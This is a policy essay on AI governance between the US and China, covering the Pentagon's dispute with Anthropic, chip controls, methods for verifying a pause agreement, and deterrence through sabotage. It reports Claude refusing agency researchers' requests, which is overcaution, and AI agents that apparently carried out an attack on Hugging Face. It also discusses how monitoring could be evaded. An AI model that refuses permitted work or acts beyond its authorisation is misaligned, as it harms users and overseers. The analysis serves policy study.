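The appeals court asked only whether Hegseth's judgment was reasonable. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the evidence that persuaded the court. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would violate its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that soldiers might die if the model refused to cooperate during a battle. It also mattered to the court that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory change it through updates. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that Anthropic later fixed the refusals, and that the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate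 the government version of Claude after delivery.

The Pentagon also fears losing control of AI, but it worries that a system will obey its manufacturer rather than its commander, while the laboratories worry about a system that disobeys people in general. An officer would see a model's refusal as a sign of an unreliable weapon, even where a safety researcher would count it as a working safeguard. Neither view is absurd. A contract that specified in advance what the model would refuse could have met part of the Pentagon's concern, but it could not have settled whether the military or the manufacturer makes the final decision.

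The real issue seems to have been whether a supplier could restrict how the Pentagon uses AI. Trump himself agreed with Xi in November that people must take part in military decisions involving AI, a principle close to a ban on fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon may not want to build such weapons and still refuse to let a supplier forbid them. Michael complains of wider limits than the two that Anthropic emphasises. On 20 November he told CNBC that the company's terms also ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

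Seventeen former national security officials, who served under presidents of both parties, asked the court to reconsider. They argue that Hegseth announced his conclusion before carrying out the review the law requires, and that the ruling lets any administration punish a company that falls out of favour. They also predict that laboratories will avoid building safeguards that could get them blacklisted, and the incentive to do so is clear. Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026). It could still raise $81.3 billion on the stock market in November, whereas a startup might have dropped its limits within a week.

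The designation was still in force in late November. Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has overturned rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a forecast. For now, the government has won in court, but it has not made Anthropic change its terms.

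The government has kept using Anthropic's technology. CNBC reported that the Pentagon relied on the company's models in the war with Iran even after the talks collapsed, and Anthropic engineers have reportedly worked on cyber operations with the National Security Agency. Michael said in May that Mythos was "a separate national security moment" because it could find and patch vulnerabilities. In November he said that the Pentagon did not use Claude for "war activities", which does not rule out other uses. This continued use makes it harder to believe that the company is a danger to national security, though armed forces that rely on a model have more to lose if it refuses an order.

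Michael also deals with Anthropic in two roles. On 20 November he called the company "definitely" a supply chain risk, and 13 days later the task force he vice-chairs was agreeing on safety deadlines with it.

### Where the two sides agree

The widest agreement is on keeping technology from China. Anthropic and OpenAI both support three bills that lawmakers want to add to the defence bill, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. The bills would require closer tracking of Nvidia chips sold abroad, tighten limits on the chip-making equipment that China can buy, and ban sales of Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. The Republican speaker of the House and the Democratic leader both want chip restrictions in the final text. The laboratories also have a commercial interest in the restrictions, because they can buy the chips that Nvidia cannot sell to their Chinese competitors.

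On chip exports to China, the laboratories are closer to Congress than to the White House. The Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May, according to licensing records, though none had shipped by then. After Jensen Huang resigned over a scandal in November, Trump pressed Nvidia's directors to take him back, and they reinstated him within two weeks. Trump says that whoever wins AI wins, and he accuses the laboratories of wanting to slow America down, yet he has been more relaxed than they have about China's supply of chips.

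Few people oppose securing model weights. Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is stealing weights from American laboratories, and says that nobody in Congress likes it. He suggests a law that would make companies fix the problem before they train more powerful models. The law would in effect limit how fast companies could develop AI, since a company that could not secure its weights would have to stop. An official who cares only about keeping the American lead could still support it, because the country loses its lead if a model is stolen. Anthropic's six-week delay, which is partly meant to improve security, shows that a laboratory can find the same argument convincing.

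Both sides also accept outside audits in principle. Under the Accord, companies must be audited but choose their own auditors, whereas Amodei wants independent testers whose findings would allow the government to block a model. This difference matters only when an auditor finds something alarming. Under the Accord, the company then decides what to do, and competition will push it towards releasing the model.

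### How China directs its laboratories

The Chinese government has more ways to steer a laboratory and faces fewer obstacles. Its 2023 rules on generative AI generally require companies that offer a public chatbot to pass a security assessment and register their algorithm. Communist Party members inside a company form a cell, which gives the party a channel to management. The state can also buy influence with a small stake. In 2021 a state-backed investor took 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained a board seat. A 2017 law requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work.

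A Chinese laboratory could hardly do what Anthropic did in March. The courts answer to the party, and business leaders remember what happened to the financial company Ant Group. In November 2020, regulators stopped it from selling shares two days before its listing, shortly after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised them in public. A company that objected to a military use of its model would probably do so quietly, if at all. The absence of public disputes is therefore not proof that Chinese laboratories and their government agree.

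These powers do not amount to pacing. The 2023 rules exempt models that a company develops without offering them to the public, so, like the American order of June, they do not restrict the feedback loop. Beijing has mostly used its influence to control what chatbots say and which suppliers companies depend on. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei chips, and that technical problems then delayed the model. Keeping Nvidia's H200s out of the mainland had a similar effect. In both cases the government slowed its own laboratories for the sake of self-reliance rather than safety.

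### Would closer state control slow development or speed it up?

Officials are often slower than companies. A state that took command of the American laboratories would probably require security clearances, which would exclude many of the foreign researchers who work there, and several agencies would want to approve each step. State control would also end the race among American laboratories. In Gan's model, laboratories hurry because each ignores most of the danger it adds. A single owner would take all of that danger into account and would gain nothing if one laboratory beat another.

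But the government could also remove constraints that companies now face. A company whose product causes a damaging cyberattack faces enormous claims, whereas people can sue the US government only where it has agreed to let them. Secrecy would make it harder for embedded evaluators to publish what they find. An official who, like Michael, regards refusals as a defect would want fewer of them. The commission that advised Congress in 2024 to copy the Manhattan Project did not intend to slow AI development.

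Pooling compute would bring a large initial gain. If three equal laboratories combined their chips, they could train a model with three times as much compute. At Scott Alexander's rate of one or two years of progress for every tenfold increase in compute, that is worth about 6 to 11 months, roughly the present lead over China. A compulsory 90-day review for each of two generations a year would delay progress by up to six months every year, so it could cancel the gain after one or two years. Both effects would be smaller in practice, because laboratories need many of their chips to serve customers and would keep working during a review. A nationalised programme could therefore be faster or slower than the companies are now, depending on rules that its managers would be free to change.

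The events of 2026 offer little guidance on how government control would affect the speed of training, because the government never tried to change it. It restricted a company's customers and military contracts, and left development to the market. Control of the laboratories would make it easier for the president to carry out whatever he wanted, and Trump wants to stay ahead. Wiblin thinks that only an event at least as shocking as the Hugging Face attack could change Trump's mind or give Congress the votes to override him, and that after a severe one the public might welcome interference with training for its own sake. A government that already controlled the laboratories could then stop their largest training runs in a day, without passing a law or persuading a judge.

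## What an agreement between rivals would have to verify

A government that is willing to slow down still has to verify that its rival is slowing down too. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness that proves compliance can also make a country less secure. New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, partly solved this problem by letting each side cover its warheads during inspections, so that inspectors could count them without learning their design. Training runs are harder to inspect without revealing secrets, because an inspector checking whether a laboratory is improving its models has to know something about what its chips are computing.

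The largest training runs are the easiest to check, since they occupy tens of thousands of chips for months. Research by AI systems is harder to check, because chips running copies of a finished model to write code and run experiments do the same kind of work as when they answer customers' questions. Better algorithms may be impossible to check, because an idea that halves the cost of training can fit on a page. The worried laboratories mainly want to slow the use of models to help build their successors, so an agreement that covered only training runs would leave out much of what they fear.

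| Method | What it detects | Secrets it exposes | How ready it is | How a cheat could escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | How much compute a country has | Size and location of the stock | Sales records exist, a joint inventory does not | Smuggled chips, undeclared production |
| Data-centre inspection | Missing or rewired chips, large training runs | Layout, customers, possibly code and data | Counting is feasible now, checking the work is experimental | A hidden site, or training disguised as customer service |
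| On-chip reporting | Where a chip is and how busy it is | Location and use, perhaps a way in for hackers | Location checks exist, checks on the work do not | Older chips, tampering, chips without the function |
| Embedded evaluators | Research by models, internal plans | Almost everything | In American laboratories only, on limited terms | A second team elsewhere |
| Intelligence | Undeclared sites and programmes | The spies' own sources, if a government uses their findings | In use | Small or disguised sites |
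| Whistleblowers | Secret projects and false declarations | Whatever the employee knows | Some legal protection in the United States, little in China | Few people know, or they are afraid |

### Counting chips and checking their work

Gan describes how these methods might fit together in Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project. The United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 when models reached the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. During the pause, each side would declare its compute, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and laboratories could train models only in the audited clusters.

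Such a scheme depends on the first declaration, and nobody could check one well today. The highest figure in Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips is more than five times the lowest. Future production would be easier to track because few factories make advanced chips, but small errors would still matter. If a country made 100,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in a year and inspectors lost track of 5 percent, 5,000 would be missing. That is more than six times the number of chips that could train a model like DeepSeek's V3 in five months, and each B300 is much faster than an H100. But 5,000 chips are far too few to train a frontier model quickly, so chip counts can verify a limit on the largest training runs much better than a limit on research.

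Inspectors inside a data centre can also check the wiring. Chips that train a large model together exchange data constantly, whereas chips that serve customers can work in small groups. A treaty could cap the speed of the connections between groups, which would leave the centre useful to customers but poorly suited to a large training run. This distinction has become less clear with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and the training favours whatever worked. Most of the computing goes into the attempts, which can run in small groups of chips.

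A stricter check would make a laboratory prove what its chips did. The laboratory would save copies of a model at intervals during training and give inspectors a digital fingerprint of each. Inspectors would repeat the training for a random sample of intervals and see whether the results matched. If the laboratory had falsified 5 percent of the intervals, checking 50 random intervals would have a 92 percent chance of catching it (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). But inspectors would need the model's weights, the training data and the code to repeat the training. They would have to work in a sealed facility that both countries trusted, and none exists. The method also cannot detect training on undeclared chips.

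On-chip reporting could show whether a chip had gone missing. A server sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built optional location software. China might object to a compulsory version. In July 2025, after members of the US Congress had proposed tracking exported chips, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. A treaty would probably need reporting hardware that engineers from both countries could examine, and older chips would lack it.

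### Insiders and spies

An embedded evaluator can find out whether a laboratory is using its models to build better ones, which chip counts don't show. The evaluator might read internal messages, question engineers and watch what the models are working on. But an evaluator sent by a rival state would learn too much about the laboratory's work.

Nuclear scientists have developed information barriers for a similar problem. These devices measure a warhead and show the inspector only a green or red light. An AI equivalent might let trusted software search a laboratory's records and answer a single agreed question, such as whether a model above a certain capability had helped to train another that month. Both sides would need to trust the software and believe the records were complete, but a laboratory could keep a second set elsewhere.

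Intelligence agencies look for the hidden site. Satellites can spot the construction, power lines and cooling of a very large data centre. They would have more trouble finding the 5,000 missing chips, because those would draw about 7 megawatts before cooling, no more than an ordinary factory. A government that learns of a hidden site from a spy may be unable to say so without exposing the spy, which makes it hard to convince the public or an ally that the other side has cheated.

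Employees may know about work that satellites cannot detect. Suppose a secret project needs 200 people, and each has a 1 percent chance of exposing it in a year. There is then an 87 percent chance that at least one of them does. If AI systems take over most of the research and the project needs only 20 people, the chance falls to 18 percent. Automating AI research, which laboratories want to pace, would thus weaken one of the better safeguards against doing it secretly. American negotiators would also take into account that whistleblowers are more likely to expose American violations than Chinese ones. Employees of American laboratories have openly called for pacing, whereas a Chinese engineer who revealed a secret state project to foreigners would risk a long prison sentence.

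### Why an agreement to pause has a clock

Gan argues that verification becomes harder as a pause continues, even if it works at the start. In his model, a leader and a follower six months behind stop improving their AI systems but continue safety research. If the follower secretly resumes development, the leader has to find out and restart before the follower catches up.

A follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. At first it gets 81 percent of its progress from what it learns from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. There is less left to learn as the gap closes, so the follower increasingly has to rely on its own slower research. When both kinds of progress run at constant speed, the relation is

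catch-up time ÷ lead in months = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u

where u is diffusion divided by the follower's own research at the moment the leader stops. If u is 3.9, the catch-up time is twice the lead.

Gan assumes that both countries keep installing chips during a pause and double their compute every six months, so a follower that starts cheating later needs less time to catch up. If compute stayed constant, the catch-up time would too. In the model, quadrupling compute only doubles the speed of research, so research capacity doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating after two years has the same gap to close as on the first day but four times the capacity, and it closes the gap in less than half the time.

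Whether cheating pays depends on the chance of getting caught in time. In Gan's example, a country gets 2.5 if both keep the agreement, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it cheats successfully. If the other side finds out in time, it restarts, and the cheat gets 1.0. Cheating stops being attractive when the chance of timely discovery, q, satisfies

q × 1.0 + (1 − q) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5

which means q must be at least 32 percent. As the catch-up time shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to reach that figure, and faster inspection costs more. Each country will pay at most 1.5 for it, since that is what it gains from an agreement compared with a race.

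| Months into the pause | Months a cheating follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Worth paying (at most 1.5)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | barely |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | no |

The cost of inspections passes 1.5 at month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but the countries would no longer want to pay for them. That date shifts a great deal when Gan changes the assumptions.

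| Assumption | Last month in which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never starts |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries must do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower's own research is about twice as fast | 8.0 |
| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |

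The eight-month case, in the second row from the bottom, may describe the United States and China better than the main example does. In the main example, the follower's own research is as fast as 1.7 percent of the leader's compute would make it. IFP estimates that American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, which would put China at about 6 percent of the American total. At Gan's rate for converting compute into research speed, Chinese research would run at a quarter of the American speed, close to the 0.27 in the eight-month case. At the main example's monitoring cost, no date in the table comes near the five years of Plan A.

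A longer pause would be worth having if it lasted. In the simulations, the risk of catastrophe is 80 percent when both countries race, 27 percent after a mutual pause of 12 months and 7 percent after one of 24 months. These figures assume that the danger ends when the first country completes its most advanced system. If the second country then completes its own, the risk after a 24-month pause is 79 percent.

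Gan stresses that the payoffs and monitoring costs are illustrative, and several of the choices make an agreement look easier than it would be. The monitoring costs include resources but not the secrets that inspectors learn, which Coe and Vaynman consider decisive. A 32 percent chance of discovery also leaves a cheat with a 68 percent chance of success. Even at the start of the pause, the most the countries are willing to spend would raise the chance of timely discovery only to 49 percent. A president who regarded a Chinese breakthrough as a disaster would be very unlikely to sign on those terms, although in the model they are more than sufficient.

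The payoffs also assume a 40 percent risk of catastrophe in a race. If Gan uses the simulated 80 percent instead, the agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather lose than restart it, and a follower that knew this would have no reason to fear being caught cheating. With a simulated risk of 28 percent, cooperation is worth so little that the agreement collapses almost immediately.

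Other assumptions in Gan's model are pessimistic. It counts a country as beaten once its rival passes the AI system it has frozen, even though in the main example a leader that waited out the full 36-month pause would still finish first. The assumption that may be easiest to change is that the growth in chips is fixed. A treaty that also limited the installation of new chips would give a paused country more time before its rival overtook it. Enforcing that limit would mean inspecting chip factories, which are easier to find than algorithms, and it would hurt Nvidia.

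If a 32 percent chance of being caught in time is enough to deter cheating, no single method has to be very good. Two independent methods that each had a 20 percent chance of catching a cheat in time would together have a 36 percent chance. Chip counts and on-chip reports are not independent, because both fail if the chips were never declared, but a whistleblower might still expose undeclared chips.

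### Do chip controls help or prevent an agreement?

Amodei wants the United States to hold firm on chip controls while it coordinates with China on safety. IFP recommends the same combination and lists tighter controls as a way to give the country "more time and leverage". A longer lead provides the time, some of which American laboratories could use for caution, and the United States has leverage because it has something China wants.

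Gan's model moderately supports this argument. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, a rough stand-in for chip controls, lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 13.3. Halving diffusion lengthens it to 14.9. Guarding models and algorithms would therefore add more than twice as much delay as the chip restriction, and Beijing would find it harder to portray better security as an attack. The model leaves out what either measure would cost.

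Critics answer that the controls make a sincere proposal for pacing look like containment. Chinese state media described Amodei's proposal that way, and American officials have made it easy to see such proposals as containment. Bessent, whose department helped write the rule on rented compute, also set up the AI dialogue with the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. A day after the Shenzhen summit, he told CNBC that human control of military AI had "nothing to do with competition". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that in the same interview he called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

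So far the controls have not stopped the two governments from talking. They agreed on the dialogue while strict controls were in force, and five days after the new rule took effect, China extended its suspension of mineral restrictions instead of retaliating. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) still expect the new controls to test the truce. But talks require little of Beijing. Nobody has asked it to admit inspectors while it is under an embargo, and a government that suspects containment would have good reason to refuse, because an inspector's report would show how well the embargo was working.

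The critics' other argument is that export controls could make verification harder. An American company knows how many chips it has sold to China, but there is no such record abroad of Huawei's chips. If controls push Chinese laboratories towards domestic chips, outsiders will be unable to track a growing share of Chinese compute. Bessent himself attributes the "paucity" of Chinese orders for the H200 to China's effort to build its own chips.

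Supporters of the controls reply that China wanted self-reliance anyway, and that Huawei's output this year is only 1 or 2 percent of American production. Both points are reasonable for now, but the second gets weaker every year. That is a reason to negotiate a chip inventory soon, while there are few Chinese chips to count. An agreement would have to include Chinese chips regardless of what Washington sold China, since no treaty could rely on Beijing's promise to buy only from Nvidia.

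Leverage is currently the weakest part of the supporters' case, because it works only if a government is prepared to give something up. Washington could, for example, offer more chips to Chinese data centres that accepted inspectors and location checks. That would give China a reason to accept monitoring, and the chips would go where outsiders could watch them. But a government will not make that offer if it refuses on principle to loosen export controls, or if it values its lead for its own sake. Bessent said in November that he expected no change in policy on Nvidia's exports.

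### The dialogue and the incident channel

The existing arrangements between the United States and China began as part of trade negotiations and involve no inspection. China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September that the first AI dialogue took place during the latest round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trump and Xi then agreed during Xi's state visit to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) describes the dialogue's purpose as exchanging views on risks and benefits.

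Bessent was more specific in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, and to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary did not list these items.

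Neither the United States nor China has said who will staff the channel, which incidents each side must report or what should happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Christopher LaRoche compares the channel to the Cold War crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow, and warns that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

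The attack on Hugging Face shows how much the missing details matter. OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to find that its own agents had probably carried it out. If the agents had broken into a Chinese company instead, the US government would have had nothing to report during that week, and Beijing would have seen an intrusion from American computers and heard nothing through the new channel. A useful rule would let governments ask about incidents as well as warn of them, and would require companies to tell their own government quickly. It would also have to specify whether it covers incidents that do little damage, like this one.

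The leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November produced the understanding on military AI but apparently no formal session of the dialogue. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the two sides had set the next session for 27 November, again under the trade-talks framework. No other report confirms the date, and it is unclear whether the session took place.

The military understanding would be very hard to verify. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, and they still have to decide which operations are "major" and how much human involvement is enough, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the AI's recommendations. An inspector might find a record that an officer approved a strike, but it would not show whether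 the officer had considered the decision or had only two seconds to approve it.

Trump also sent conflicting signals about going further. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that at the summit Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on AI safety, while Trump opposed global regulation. Yet Trump told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to Mint. He might accept rules that the two governments agree on and reject those of an international body, but he has not said which rules he means.

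### Small steps towards verification

Some proposals would build on the dialogue without requiring either country to reveal much. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting by sharing nonsensitive technical information. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri proposes that the two governments discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Each government could enforce these rules at home, and the other could test the released model to see whether the rules had worked. But a company could keep using an unreleased model for research, so the rules would do little about the feedback loop.

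The Institute for Progress (IFP) concentrates on the verification technology that is still missing. Its 23 recommendations to American policymakers include a consortium of government and industry that would build prototype verification tools, provide hardware to test them on and coordinate the construction of a fully verifiable data centre. It wants the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation to fund the research, and it wants the Commerce Department's testing office to receive at least $84 million a year. Intelligence agencies would develop ways to monitor foreign compute without anyone's permission. The United States would use its dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and to prepare verification measures.

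These steps are designed not to commit anyone to slowing down. IFP considers the risks of automated research plausible but poorly understood, and looks for measures that would be worth taking even if the risks turned out to be small. A verifiable data centre is arguably one such measure, because the same tools would help catch smugglers and thieves.

However, IFP's own definition of pacing would be hard to verify. Above certain thresholds of danger, companies would move chips and staff away from the riskiest automated research and into safety work or services for customers. The chips would stay on, so an inspector would have to establish what they were being used for, and safety research can look almost identical to capability research. Checking that the chips were off would be much simpler, but switching them off would also give up their benefits, and the companies would resist it more.

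Other countries could supply inspectors whom neither rival controls. IFP wants countries with national AI institutes to develop verification skills together. Britain has such an institute, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, has proposed a pact on AI. But Britain also signed the San Francisco Declaration on securing the American-led supply chain, so China might doubt that British inspectors are independent of the United States. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed it too. A team acceptable to both sides might also need members from countries that joined WAICO, a Chinese-led organisation.

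### Threatening sabotage instead

*Superintelligence Strategy* offers an alternative that requires no treaty. Its authors are the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now at Meta. They argue that any major power would stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage in AI if it could. It could spy on the rival's project, secretly damage its training runs with cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. Since each side knows this, neither should try to gain such an advantage. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

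The proposal assumes that states will keep seeking power. It requires a president to see that racing for dominance would fail, but not to believe the laboratories' warnings or trust Beijing. Large data centres are also vulnerable because their locations are known and they need a great deal of power and cooling.

But a state that threatens sabotage needs much of the information that a treaty would require. It has to learn that its rival is close to a breakthrough while there is still time to act. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas a data centre where an AI system has begun to improve itself quickly may look from outside like any other busy data centre. A state acts too late if it sets its threshold for sabotage too high, and attacks a nuclear power over an ordinary training run if it sets it too low. The two sides would also have to agree roughly on where the threshold lies, or one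 could cross it without realising.

Gan's point about timing also applies here. As a country's compute grows, it needs less time to get from a level of AI capability its rival tolerates to one its rival would go to war over. A rapid push on a small, hidden cluster would be even harder to stop, because the rival might not know where to attack.

Defenders of the idea can reply that uncertainty also deters, because a government that does not know what would provoke an attack may avoid anything that might. They can add that laboratories are so easy to infiltrate that rivals may see more than outsiders assume. This second point may be right, but it depends on poor security at laboratories that are now spending time and money to guard their weights. A company that kept Chinese spies out would make its model harder to steal, but it would also leave Beijing less certain how close the United States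 was to a breakthrough.

Sabotage would also make the incident channel less useful. If each country were known to secretly damage the other's training runs, engineers who found a model behaving strangely would have to consider both a fault in the model and a foreign attack. A government that had caused the problem would have a strong motive to deny it, and a government that received an honest warning about an escaped AI system would have less reason to believe it.
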